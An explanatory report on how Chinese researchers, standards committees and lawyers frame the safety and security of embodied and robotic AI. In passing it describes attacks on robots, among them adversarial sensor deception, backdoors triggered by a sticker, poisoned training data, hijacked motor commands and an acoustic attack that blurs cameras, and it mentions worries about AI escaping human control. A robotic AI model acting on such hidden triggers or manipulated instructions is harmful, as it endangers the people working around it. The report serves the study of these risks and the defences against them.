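# How Chinese researchers and policymakers frame the safety of embodied and robotic AI

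## Embodied AI, the Chinese institutions and the word anquan

Embodied AI (*jushen zhineng* in Chinese), also called physical AI, is artificial intelligence that senses, decides and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot, a robotic arm or a vehicle. China's leadership has made it a national priority, and Chinese engineers, lawyers, standards committees and ministries now write a good deal about its *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. Their concerns differ. Someone drafting a factory standard may worry about crushed hands, a network specialist about hijacked robots, and a university researcher about models that ignore human values.

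### What counts as embodied AI

Chinese definitions of embodied AI differ little. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He, who define it as a system that perceives and acts through a physical body, and that gains information, makes decisions and adapts by interacting with its environment. *具身智能安全* ("Embodied AI Safety"; 陆, 黄 and colleagues, 2025), an account of a 2025 expert meeting, opens with nearly the same words. *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* ("Key Challenges and Technologies of Embodied AI"; 郝, 汤 and 郑) adds that such a system decides on actions that change the real world, which is the point that matters most for safety. Xiong Youjun, who runs a state-backed robot centre in Beijing, told the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2025) that a chatbot only moves its lips, while embodied AI does the work.

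Embodied AI includes much more than humanoids, although they get most of the attention. 汉坤 (2026), the law firm Han Kun, counts industrial arms, surgical and warehouse robots, delivery machines and smart vehicles, and notes that a human shape does not determine a product's technical or legal character. *网络安全标准化技术研究报告——工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (周, 蔡 and colleagues, 2026), a study of industrial embodied AI for the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, distinguishes embodied robots from ordinary factory robots, which fall outside the category. Ordinary factory robots repeat a preset program, usually behind a fence, while embodied robots perceive their surroundings and work out their next move among people.

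Few humanoids do useful work yet. According to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, Chinese firms made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots. Most working humanoids are in small trials, and in many of the impressive videos the robot is following a script or being controlled remotely. Chinese authors who write about humanoid safety therefore have few accidents to study and are largely describing machines they expect in the future.

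### How a robot plugs in a connector

An official planning form for humanoid trials, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, includes a worked example about testing battery packs before they leave the production line. A worker plugs in and pulls out a test connector carrying several hundred volts, which risks an electric arc. In the example, a humanoid takes over this job. It must recognise ports, cables and plugs with at least 98 per cent accuracy, place the plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree, finish a cycle in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99 per cent of the time. At that pace, a 1 per cent failure rate means two or three failed operations an hour.

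Chinese engineers commonly divide such a machine into three parts. Jiang Shuqiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose talk 陆 and colleagues summarise, named them a "brain" for decisions and planning, a "cerebellum" for motion control, and the physical body. On the battery line they would work roughly like this:

1. The brain, often a large model trained on text and images, receives the camera picture and the order to test the pack. It works out which plug belongs in which port and breaks the job into steps: grasp, line up, push, wait, pull.
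2. The cerebellum turns each step into joint angles and motor forces, and corrects them many times a second as the plug meets the port.
3. The body carries out the movement. Its cameras and force sensors send back the result, and the loop starts again.

Each part can fail separately: the brain may pick the wrong port, the cerebellum may miss by two millimetres, or a finger joint may slip. Chinese specialists use "decision security" to refer to the first kind of failure, including wrong choices caused by an attacker. Jiang's own example was a robot finding its way around, which requires that its eyes not be crooked, its brain not be muddled and its feet not be lame.

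Some developers replace the brain and the cerebellum with a single neural network, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements. According to MERICS, Google DeepMind built the first, and the Chinese firm Galbot has separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work. The specialists whom 陆 and colleagues report on thought that this design was promising but lacked robot data, and that the layered design was doing better in complex settings such as driving. In *具身智能机器人技术演进与未来展望* ("Embodied Intelligent Robots: Technical Evolution and Outlook"), 徐, 郭 and colleagues identify a third design, built around "world models" that predict the results of an action. The choice of design affects safety because engineers can put a check between the plan and the movement in a layered robot, while a single network may not produce a plan to check.

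### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* covers both safety (freedom from accidental harm) and security (protection against attackers), which English speakers usually separate. In the embodied AI entries of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), one sentence on perception covers both deliberate signal spoofing and sudden changes in light. An English-speaking organisation might well send the first problem to its security team and the second to its safety engineers. Grouping them makes some sense for a robot, because either problem can cause its arm to hit a worker.

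Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and their choice affects how the text reads. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard on generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, has "basic security requirements" in the English title its Chinese drafters gave it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated this as "basic safety requirements", reasoning that the drafters deal mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with sabotage. In a draft AI law, CSET translators chose between the two words case by case. TC260's framework has "Safety" in its official English title, but CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* calls the previous version the "AI Security Governance Framework". Jeffrey Ding's newsletter,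 ChinAI, uses both words in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Translating *anquan* as either "security" or "safety" can mislead, so the hazard an author describes is a better guide to the meaning than the English word. "Security" suggests hacking and obscures accidents. The word "safety" can obscure political concerns, as the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese official language, shows by pointing out that the generative AI standard lists 31 main risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top. That warning is fair, but it applies more to chatbots than to robot arms, because the standard was written for services that can shape public opinion. Chinese authors' own English translations in work on embodied AI show the range of meanings. 周 and colleagues use *anquan* four times in a list of an industrial robot's properties and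 translate it in turn as "Physical Safety", "Cyber Security", "Control Robustness" and "Cognitive Trustworthiness".

### Alignment, control and functional safety

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Chinese authors use the term in that sense, and TC260 lists insufficient "safety alignment" in training among the defects of models. For robots, the term sometimes has a broader meaning. The specialists in the account by 陆 and colleagues agreed that an embodied system needs alignment with both human values and physical feedback, so that its decisions are consistent with the laws of physics. A robot that tried to help someone by lifting a car too heavy for it would fail the second requirement.

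Controllability means that people can supervise, pause, adjust, take over or stop a system. In industrial policy the same Chinese word, *kekong*, can also mean not depending on foreign suppliers. The same meeting ended with an appeal, on grounds of embodied AI safety, for domestic hardware and software and an "independent and controllable" supply chain. Readers need the surrounding text to tell whether an author calling for controllable robots wants an emergency stop or a Chinese-made chip.

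Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260 makes preventing it a governing principle and wants AI to remain under human control at all times. But the Chinese term, *shikong*, also covers much smaller events. Under a heading about *shikong*, 周 and colleagues describe a collaborative robot arm that accelerates without warning and pins a car worker against a fixture. The word's frequency is therefore a poor measure of how much Chinese authors fear an AI that escapes human authority.

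Functional safety is the long-standing engineering practice of reducing the risk from malfunctioning equipment to an accepted level. The IEC's *functional safety* (2013) entry defines it in terms of units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". A typical result is an emergency stop that works every time someone presses it. The practice leaves a gap for AI, because a robot can carry out a bad plan without any part malfunctioning.

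### Who writes the documents

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the lead ministry for the robot industry. On 26 December 2025 it set up a technical committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, known as HEIS, to write industry standards. *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports that the committee has 76 members, more than half of them from companies, all of which are Chinese-owned. MIIT's chief engineer chairs it, some of its vice-chairmen come from the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot, and one of its six working groups deals with safety. With that membership, HEIS is unlikely to adopt a rule that the leading manufacturers cannot meet.

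The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including public AI services. TC260 writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under its guidance. 新华网's notice *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a data and technology centre belonging to the Cyberspace Administration among the bodies that worked on version 3.0, alongside research institutes and companies. The Ministry of Science and Technology has a smaller role in product rules and is relevant here mainly for its role in research programmes and research ethics.

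Two state institutes do much of the drafting. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) publishes reports and safety tests. The 2025 report that ChinAI translated was written by people from CAICT, an industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) hosts the secretariat of TC260 and is listed first among the drafters of the generative AI standard. CESI and CAICT each have a deputy secretary-general in HEIS, so when a TC260 text and a HEIS text agree, it may be because the same few offices worked on both. The committees may also be rivals. SESEC speculates that HEIS will complicate an existing competition between MIIT's AI committee and the national AI standards subcommittee, whose secretariat CESI also hosts.

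The China Computer Federation, a learned society, convened the meeting that 陆 and colleagues wrote up. More than twenty specialists attended, most of them from universities and a few from firms such as Unitree and Tencent. The federation's appeals are not binding, but university researchers can contribute to official texts. Zhejiang, Fudan, Peking and Tsinghua universities are among the drafters of the generative AI standard.

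### What force the documents have

The table runs from the most binding kind of document to the least. (Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, stand between laws and ministry rules.)

| Document | Issuer and force | What it shows about official thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature; binds everyone | A position the whole state has settled on, usually in general terms |
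| Ministry rule | A ministry or the Cyberspace Administration; binds those it covers | What a regulator is ready to enforce |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities; firms may not make, import or sell what fails it | A danger for which the state will impose costs on industry |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The same authorities; voluntary unless a rule, licence or contract invokes it | What regulators, institutes and large firms could agree on |
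| Industry standard | A ministry such as MIIT; voluntary on similar terms | The priorities of one ministry and its sector |
| Guideline | A ministry or committee; steers officials and drafters without penalties | Where policy is heading, including dangers that no rule covers yet |
| Institute report | CAICT, CESI and similar bodies; no force | Ideas on offer to ministries, often from people who draft standards |
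| Academic paper | Its authors; no force | What researchers find worth studying; little about the government directly |

The upper rows of the table contain little about robots. In March 2026, 周 and colleagues counted one mandatory national standard on AI safety, twelve recommended standards and one technical document. The mandatory standard covers labels on AI-generated content. They found no safety policy anywhere written specifically for industrial embodied AI. Their study belongs near the bottom of the table because it offers reference and advice to people who write standards.

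Chinese standards and guidelines can have more practical force than their formal status suggests. The generative AI standard is only recommended, but it supports the filing procedure, and the China Media Project explains that companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before they can legally launch it. CSET describes 2024 guidance from MIIT as dictating how China should formulate its AI standards.

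A document's legal rank is also a poor measure of how much it reveals. TC260's framework is a guideline with no penalties, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated version 2.0 as a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. That seems right, as long as the views of experts and advisers are not mistaken for those of the leadership. A law would be stronger evidence of what the leadership has decided, but it would reveal less about what anyone thinks about robots.

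### How to read a framing

A framing is an author's choice of what counts as the danger, its cause, its remedy and the party responsible. Identifying these four things in every text makes it possible to compare a ministry's planning form with a laboratory paper, even when the two share no vocabulary.

On the battery line, the officials behind the planning form see the electric arc as the danger, manual handling as the cause and the humanoid as the remedy. The factory and the robot suppliers that join it in the trial are responsible for making the remedy work. TC260, by contrast, treats the same sort of machine as a possible hazard. Its entry on physical execution lists injured people and disrupted production among the dangers, and "hallucinated" decisions by the model, errors of perception, faulty control algorithms and broken hardware among the causes. The remedies are technical and managerial,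 and the framework divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users.

If a document doesn't name a responsible party, the reason may be that the law is unsettled, not that the author is evading the question. Participants in the meeting that 陆 and colleagues describe said openly that the law had not settled who is responsible for an accident with a self-driving vehicle. Other omissions are due to a document's scope. Someone drafting a standard for emergency stops would leave out AI systems with goals of their own because they fall outside the assignment, but may still worry about them a great deal.

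## What Chinese engineers and lawyers count as embodied AI safety

Chinese engineers who specialise in embodied AI safety focus mostly on attackers, while legal scholars give more attention to privacy in the home and to who pays when a robot hurts someone. The engineers set out their views at length at the China Computer Federation's Xiuhu meeting, which 陆 and colleagues wrote up in July 2025. Its five sessions covered the general outlook, algorithms and control, connecting digital and physical systems, multimodal models and alignment, and networks and data.

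### Who spoke at the Xiuhu meeting

The federation chose the guests. Of the 23 speakers, 21 worked at universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. 陆 and colleagues identify none of them as a lawyer, official or factory safety engineer. About a dozen talks dealt mainly with attacks, network security or privacy. Shen Chao of Xi'an Jiaotong University, for example, analysed large models and robots in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard goals of information security.

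Other Chinese researchers rank the field's problems differently. 郝, 汤 and 郑 name data, models and optimisation as the key challenges. Zheng Nanning, Yang Meng and colleagues (2026), in *具身智能发展趋势与展望* ("Embodied Intelligence: Development Trends and Prospects"), list opaque models, computing power, scarce data and an immature industry, with safety coming up mainly under opaque models. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Embodied Intelligence*, put security and privacy at the centre, but one of them, Su Zhou, had spoken at the Xiuhu meeting. The meeting is therefore good evidence of how Chinese security researchers see robots, but weaker evidence of how Chinese roboticists in general see them.

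The write-up also has a security background. The first two of its seven compilers, Lu Xuancun and Huang Zhengxian, are lead authors on POEX, a paper on tricking robots into carrying out harmful instructions. The compilers mention heated discussion but record only the points of agreement, so a "consensus" in their account may have had many keen supporters, or only a few and no objections.

### Perception, decision and execution

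Zhu Haojin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of the meeting's two executive chairs, argued that embodied AI breaks down the boundary between the digital and physical worlds, so a network attack can directly cause physical harm. Zhu traced this danger along a three-link chain. The table lists the attacks Zhu named at each link and adds an example from the battery line, where a humanoid plugs a high-voltage test connector into a battery pack.

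| Link | Attacks Zhu named | How it might look on the battery line |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Deceiving the sensors; adversarial inputs, which attackers design to fool a model | A printed pattern beside the port makes the robot see the port in the wrong place |
| Decision | A backdoor hidden in the model; poisoned training data | The robot works normally until it sees a certain sticker, then chooses the wrong port |
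| Execution | Hijacking or altering the commands to the motors | The robot plans a gentle push, and an intruder multiplies the force |

Dong Shiquan, Fang Dongliang and colleagues (2026) explain in *具身智能决策风险安全研究综述* ("Survey of Decision-making Risks and Safety in Embodied Artificial Intelligence") why the middle link, which decision security covers, now needs separate attention. Earlier robots followed rules, but a robot built on a large model draws on learned knowledge, accepts open-ended language and reasons in ways outsiders cannot follow. Dong and colleagues criticize existing research for concentrating on perception or ethics and lacking a systematic framework for decisions. They also trace how a risk grows as it passes along the chain. If the battery robot misreads a label, its planner builds a sensible plan on the mistake and its motors carry out that plan accurately, so nothing in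 the movement looks wrong.

Their defences include fixed limits on what the robot may do, rejecting a command when the robot's sensors disagree, and shutting down when the risk rises. Another is reachability verification, which calculates the states a robot could reach by following a plan and rejects the plan if any of them is dangerous. Dong and colleagues assess each method by its speed, the computing power it needs and the complexity of the task. Speed matters because a check that takes two seconds is of little use to an arm that corrects its movements many times a second.

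Li Mohan of Guangzhou University extended the analysis from one robot to a whole company. An attacker might take control of a single robot, break into the workshop network and disrupt the production schedule, or enter through one of the company's externally accessible services. In the last two cases, each robot could follow its instructions correctly and still contribute to an accident.

The participants also identified a weakness in the decision link that does not require an attacker. Fast-moving machines such as self-driving cars need either very quick communications or enough computing power on board. To fit a large model into a robot, developers shrink it by removing some of its connections or storing its numbers less precisely. The participants agreed that researchers had not adequately studied how this affects safety. A laboratory could test the full model, find it safe and then install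 a smaller one that behaves differently. The participants asked for strict testing of the model that runs on the robot, with safety checks before or after it. They also wanted designers to define at the outset what a robot may and may not do in each task.

### Attacks that start with sound or light

Ji Xiaoyu of Zhejiang University described attacks that begin in the physical world and do their damage through the software. The weakness, in Ji's account, is a mismatch between the physical signal that reaches a component and the digital value that the component reports. An attack has three steps:

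1. The attacker produces a physical signal, such as a sound, a beam of light or an electromagnetic pulse.
2. The signal enters through a sensor, a motor or the power supply, which turns it into false data or a disturbance.
3. The algorithm, which has weaknesses of its own, acts on it, and the robot endangers itself or its surroundings.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated one such attack in *Poltergeist* (2021), which Dong and colleagues cite. Many cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture. Sound at the right frequency makes those sensors register false movement, and the picture blurs when the camera compensates for it. The object-recognition software may then miss an object or mistake it for something else. A firewall would not detect this attack because it doesn't involve breaking into a computer.

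Ji called the resulting wrong perceptions and decisions "hallucination of the mind" and the resulting dangerous movement "loss of control of the body". Ji preferred to build protection into sensors at the design stage, and compared this to editing genes before birth instead of vaccinating afterwards. This makes component makers responsible for much of a robot's security. The argument is persuasive for new machines, but a company cannot easily replace every sensor in robots it has already sold, so those robots would still need protection added later. Hu Pengfei of Shandong University proposed combining acoustic, optical, electromagnetic and electrical defences, because these attacks bypass protection that monitors only the network.

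Participants agreed at the end of the session that robots need a "safe execution boundary". Designers should consider both ordinary interference and deliberate attacks, and a robot in a high-risk setting should be able to protect itself and reduce its functions. On the battery line, the robot might withdraw the plug and wait for a person when the camera and the force sensor give conflicting readings.

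### Failures without an attacker

Jiang Shuqiang's four requirements for robot navigation were sound eyes, a sound brain, sound feet and learning that is not skewed. A robot trained mainly in tidy offices, for example, may do badly in a cluttered flat even if its camera, planner and wheels all work. Any of the four can fail without an attacker, so Jiang's list is closer to "safety" in the English sense than Zhu's chain is. Jiang also argued that testing one algorithm at a time is not enough, because a robot perceives, answers questions, reasons, moves and learns at once. The combination could fail even if each skill passed its own test.

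Xu Wenyuan, the meeting's other executive chair, had worked with Ji and two others on a framework that can include both kinds of problem. It covers the information, physical and social domains, and separates the security of the robot itself from that of its interactions and its applications. The social domain is the main difference from Zhu's chain, which ends when the motors move. A care robot that no one has hacked and never drops anything could still harm the person it looks after, for instance by passing on what it hears. Even so, Xu and colleagues start from vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit, and say that personal, social and national security are at stake.

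Ordinary collisions received little attention at Xiuhu. One of the meeting's five closing points was that researchers should develop ways to prevent injuries when people interact with robots, but no speaker made collisions the main subject of a talk. Other Chinese engineers treat them as the central problem. In *具身智能赋能的个性化人机安全协作* ("Embodied Intelligence Enabled Personalized Human-Robot Safe Collaboration", 2026), safety means keeping a worker and a robot far enough apart. The paper's system uses camera images and the worker's body mass index to estimate the space the worker's body occupies, and predicts where the worker's arms will go next. It then calculates the minimum safe distance under ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

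The engineers tested the system in simulation, using recordings of human movement. It ran 30 times a second and gave 29 warnings in 60 frames, or about two seconds. That suggests it can notice a person coming too close, but a worker warned that often would probably soon ignore the warnings. A crushed hand is probably the accident a factory manager fears most, but a survey that searched only for discussions of hacking or alignment would miss this kind of work, because it involves no attacker and no question of human values.

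### Aligning a robot with values and with physics

Yang Yaodong of Peking University, whose group also developed the SafeVLA training method, divided the safety of embodied models into two parts. Endogenous safety is the model's ability to follow human values of its own accord when it makes decisions in the real world. Exogenous safety is its ability to cope with outside interference, including deliberate attacks and situations unlike those in its training. For example, a kitchen robot that agrees to put bleach in someone's soup lacks endogenous safety, while one that would refuse but mistakes an unfamiliar bottle of bleach for vinegar lacks exogenous safety.

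Chinese authors don't all mean the same thing by "endogenous." Dong and colleagues also divide threats into endogenous and exogenous, but they count hallucination, overfitting (learning the training examples too narrowly) and hardware failure as endogenous. A broken joint would be an endogenous threat, though it has nothing to do with a model's values. Luo Hongbin of Beihang University used the same Chinese term as Yang to mean security that engineers build into a network from the start. An author who calls for endogenous safety may therefore want better values, fewer malfunctions or a better network protocol.

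Yang also argued for aligning robots with physical feedback as well as human values. The session adopted this view, and its participants added that the two kinds of alignment should check and complement each other. For example, a robot aligned with human values could still spill a pan of boiling water near a child by turning too fast, while a robot able to carry the pan perfectly might not recognize that it should wait until the child has moved.

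English-speaking researchers would probably call much of the physical half competence or robustness. Chinese researchers have a reason to use "alignment" for both halves, because in both, developers correct a model with feedback, either from people or from the results of its movements. But this makes it hard to tell from the word alone what a Chinese paper is about. Dong and colleagues list "semantic-physical alignment", the problem of matching what words mean to what happens in the world, among the open challenges of decision security. Even if developers solved that problem completely, a robot could still carry out a cruel order with great precision.

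Values were a limited part of the discussion at the meeting. Besides Yang, Li Qi of Tsinghua University discussed them directly, as the last of four layers of risk after the network, the program code and the reliability of the model's decisions. Li proposed correcting a system's values with existing alignment techniques for large models. In the summary by 陆 and colleagues, neither Li nor Yang discussed a model that hides its aims from its testers.

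### Control over robots and control over suppliers

The meeting's three closing appeals were for safety standards and a testing platform, for domestic hardware and software, and for closer ties between industry, research and teaching. In the second appeal, controllability has its industrial meaning. The appeal's stated aims were to protect the security of China's embodied AI industry and increase the country's international influence, and it did not mention stopping a robot or taking over from it.

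Zheng and colleagues use both meanings of "controllable" in one article. When they discuss large models, they warn that opaque decisions make a robot's behaviour hard to predict and limit its "controllable development". They want models that can reason about cause and effect. In their policy advice, "independent and controllable" describes a Chinese innovation system and Chinese open-source platforms, which they say would free developers from the unfair terms of American sites such as GitHub. The abstract of *面向人机物高效融合与协作的具身智能技术体系*, a paper on how people, robots and their surroundings can work together, uses only the industrial meaning, when it refers to a domestic ecosystem running on China's computing network.

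The two meanings overlap in places. Lü Yongqiang of Tsinghua recommended trusted chips as the foundation for a robot's security, and Wang Zhen of Northwestern Polytechnical University said that protection had to run from the hardware supply chain up to the core algorithms. A company that cannot inspect a foreign chip has some reason to worry about what is in it. But buying Chinese parts does not make a robot's decisions easier to understand or remove the need for a working stop button. It therefore makes sense to count calls for domestic parts as industrial policy, except where an author names a specific weakness in a foreign component.

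### A minority view on human survival

Tian Chen of Nanjing University was the only speaker whose main subject was the future of humanity. Tian argued that humans may cease to be the only dominant intelligence on Earth as AI systems gain the ability to act physically. Tian cited Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who now warns of their dangers, and spoke of mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth and a possible threat to human survival. Tian wanted researchers to look beyond the technical safety of single systems and study how intelligent machines and human society could remain safe together.

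The organisers had put this talk in the session on networks and data, where the agreed points concerned communication protocols, privacy and delay. The meeting's closing statement said that embodied AI would have serious consequences if it got out of control, but did not mention human survival. Tian's view was clearly not the group's main concern. The other speakers' silence is harder to interpret, because the federation had asked them to talk about the security of robots. Some may share Tian's worries but not think them relevant to a talk on sensors.

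Prominent Chinese scientists outside the meeting share Tian's concern. 清华大学智能产业研究院 (2024), Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, reported in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：AI安全是“全球公共产品”* that the computer scientist Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) and the institute's dean, Zhang Yaqin, had joined Western scientists in a statement in Venice. They warned that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and that scientists did not yet have the means to control advanced systems. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) published a Fudan University report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"). Its advisers included Fan Kefeng of CESI, so at least one person from the institutes that draft China's standards has taken part in that discussion. Both documents concern AI in general, and neither shows that Chinese researchers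 expect the threat to come from robots.

Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, connects extreme risks with physical machines more directly in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance"). Weng compares the worst possible AI accident to Chernobyl and argues that regulators should plan for it as if it were certain to happen. Weng proposes that companies whose robots can act physically pay a deposit in proportion to the greatest damage the robots could do, and that critical systems have a physical cut-off, like a circuit breaker, that works independently of the software. Weng also suggests keeping a group of people entirely apart from AI so that it could never learn how they think, an idea from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The school trains party officials, but a student's article is not party policy. Still, the deposit and the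 cut-off are practical, and officials could adopt them without sharing Weng's fears.

### Privacy, deletion and liability

Chinese lawyers start from the privacy risk of a robot that can enter private rooms. Li Zhi and Chen Yingying (2025) of Shanghai University, in *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* ("Cooperative Governance of Data Privacy Risks of Embodied Intelligent Agents"), give the example of a household robot that enters a private room while cleaning and keeps recording with its camera or laser scanner. They consider this a violation of the peace of private space, which Article 1032 of China's Civil Code protects. A humanlike robot can also obtain information because people tend to trust it. Li and Chen describe health robots that ask about a user's sleep and gradually draw out details of symptoms and medicines.

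Consent is a weak protection in these conditions because a user who agrees to data collection when first switching on a robot cannot know which rooms it will enter or who will visit next year. Li and Chen propose permission that changes with the situation. The robot would stop recording at the door of a private room and ask before continuing. A user with guests could switch off its camera and microphone with one command.

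Deletion is harder. Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives people the right to have their data deleted, but Li and Chen point out that it assumes the data sits in one place. A robot may store fragments on board, in the cloud and on other robots. The data also continues to influence any model trained on it after the original records are gone, which they call an "algorithmic shadow". Two of the Xiuhu engineers were working on the technical side of this problem. Wang Qian of Wuhan University discussed how to remove training data from a model in a way that others can verify, while Wang Zhibo of Zhejiang University warned that the removal can itself leak private information. A court could therefore order a company to delete someone's data completely before anyone knows how to do so safely.

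Li and Chen use "decisions out of control" to describe events much smaller than the one Tian fears. A robot might share information about a family's habits with an advertiser without permission, or hurt someone because its model produced an action nobody had predicted. They add that several robots, each running an apparently safe algorithm, could together produce an unexpected result.

Responsibility for such events is the main legal dispute. Some Chinese scholars would give robots a form of legal personality. Others would treat robots as products, as dangerous activities or as something like employees whose employer must pay. Li and Chen reject personality for robots, which have neither a human body nor the assets with which a company can meet a claim. They fear that treating a robot as a person would let its makers escape their duties, and they divide those duties among the people and companies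 around it:

| Party | Main duties | When it would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Disclose how the system processes data; keep its decisions explainable | In high-risk uses such as medicine, even if it took proper care |
| Manufacturer | Encrypt sensors; fit security chips; keep supplying security updates | When faulty hardware leaks data |
| Seller | Explain default settings, such as a microphone that starts with the robot | When it hides them and the user gives up data unknowingly |
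| User | Respect the limits on data collection; remove identities from workers' biometric data | When misuse causes the leak |

If several parties contribute to the harm, each would pay according to its share in causing it. Determining those shares requires reconstructing what happened inside the robot. Tao Jianhua of Tsinghua told the Xiuhu meeting that explaining how large models work is still a major unsolved problem, so developers may be unable to meet the duty of explanation that Li and Chen give them. Liability without fault avoids part of this difficulty, because a patient injured by a medical robot would have to prove only that a defect in the algorithm caused the injury, not that the developer was careless. For household cleaning and other low-risk uses, Li and Chen would keep the ordinary fault rule, so a family would still have to show what the developer did wrong, with little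 evidence beyond the damage itself.

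## What literature surveys from Chinese universities cover

A literature survey sorts a field's papers under headings, which show what researchers have published and what they consider part of the subject. In English-language surveys led from China, most headings on embodied AI safety concern attackers, and much less space covers robots that break down, meet unfamiliar conditions or pursue the wrong goal. However, these surveys often use the word "attack" for accidents too, and there is little sign that the emphasis on attackers is specifically Chinese.

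### Where the authors work

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) reviews more than 500 papers. Seven of the 13 institutions on its title page are in Singapore, Australia or the United States, but 27 of its 38 authors work in mainland China or Hong Kong, including 19 at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both corresponding authors are at Fudan, so it is fair to call the survey Fudan-led.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has 38 authors, but only four of them work abroad. Of their 31 affiliations, 28 are in mainland China or Hong Kong, including several robot and AI companies. A February survey by Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) has eight authors, all at Shandong University. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University led the survey of security and privacy by Wang and colleagues.

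Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, two other Chinese institutions and University College London wrote a survey published in the journal *Machine Intelligence Research*, according to TranSpread's press release about it, *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026). Chinese and British public funders supported the work.

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers an earlier point of comparison. One of its four authors, Mohan Li, shares a name with the Guangzhou University specialist who spoke at the Xiuhu meeting, but that is weak evidence of where the team is based. The survey is therefore more useful for showing how the subject has changed than for showing what Chinese institutions think.

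These surveys are not fully independent. Yue Zhang of Shandong University worked on both the Ma and the Feng surveys. Feng's co-authors include Yang Yaodong, who spoke at Xiuhu, and Lu Cewu, whose definition of embodied AI is similar to those in many Chinese texts. When two surveys agree, it may be partly because the same people helped write them.

### Five layers of ability and danger

Li and colleagues organise their survey around the idea that every ability a robot gains creates new ways for it to fail. They arrange these abilities in five layers, each including the ones before it.

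| Layer | What it adds | Example | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensing the surroundings | A door that recognises faces | Deceived or jammed sensors; hidden triggers planted during training |
| Cognition | Understanding scenes and instructions | A museum guide robot | Instructions that get round safety rules; objects the model imagines |
| Planning | Choosing steps and routes | A self-driving car | Harmful plans; collisions; conflict within a team of robots |
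| Action and interaction | Moving objects and working with people | A robotic arm or humanoid | Corrupted movements; unsafe handovers; misplaced trust |
| Agentic system | Lasting memory, use of software tools, changing itself | Future robots | Corrupted or leaked memory; misused tools; safety that erodes as the robot learns |

As in the three-link chain described at Xiuhu, a mistake in perception can carry through to every later stage. Li and colleagues divide the decision link into understanding and planning, and add the agentic layer. Their account of that layer is partly a forecast, because most of the 24 studies in its table of attacks tested software agents, not robots. They assume that robots with similar memories and tools will have similar weaknesses.

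Li and colleagues also drew on research about vision, language and multimodal models, choosing papers "with clear embodied relevance". They give no search terms, databases or exclusion criteria. Their proportions therefore reflect their judgement of relevance, and another team could arrive at different ones.

Even so, some imbalances are too large to be an accident of which papers were selected. For the models that control a robot's movements, the survey's table lists 15 studies of backdoors, or hidden triggers, and only one defence. Li and colleagues found no defences designed for backdoors in speech recognition or 3D perception. A company that buys a trained model would have few published methods for checking it for backdoors.

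Combining sensors is another weak point. Engineers often give a robot both a camera and a laser scanner so that one can make up for the other's errors. But one study in the survey found that delaying the scanner's data by one frame cut a standard score for 3D object detection by 88.5 per cent. Another found that training a system to resist attacks on one sensor could make it more vulnerable to attacks on the others. A slow connection could also delay the data without any attacker, so the first finding matters for ordinary safety too.

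Injuries during normal work with people get very little space. In a survey of more than 500 works, the paragraph on passing objects between robots and people covers seven. The next paragraph, on trust, includes a finding that a robot's unpredictable movements can make people anxious even when it meets every engineering safety requirement. A factory manager would probably want to know much more about both subjects.

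### The gaps that Fudan's team names

Li and colleagues end with six open problems:

- Researchers cannot measure the worst dangers directly, because the experiments would put people at risk.
- Safety findings from one type of robot often fail to carry over to another.
- There is no systematic way to study how people and robots misread, mislead or over-trust each other.
- Sensors, motors and frames have weaknesses that software cannot always correct.
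- General-purpose robot models can behave in too many ways for anyone to test them all.
- Laws, certification and shared reporting of accidents are underdeveloped.

All of these problems extend beyond deliberate attacks. The survey notes, for instance, that a rigid robot with powerful motors and sharp edges is dangerous even when its software works correctly. It recommends softer materials, gentler motors and brakes that still work when other parts fail. These remedies are familiar from traditional safety engineering, but the survey's main chapters contain little about them.

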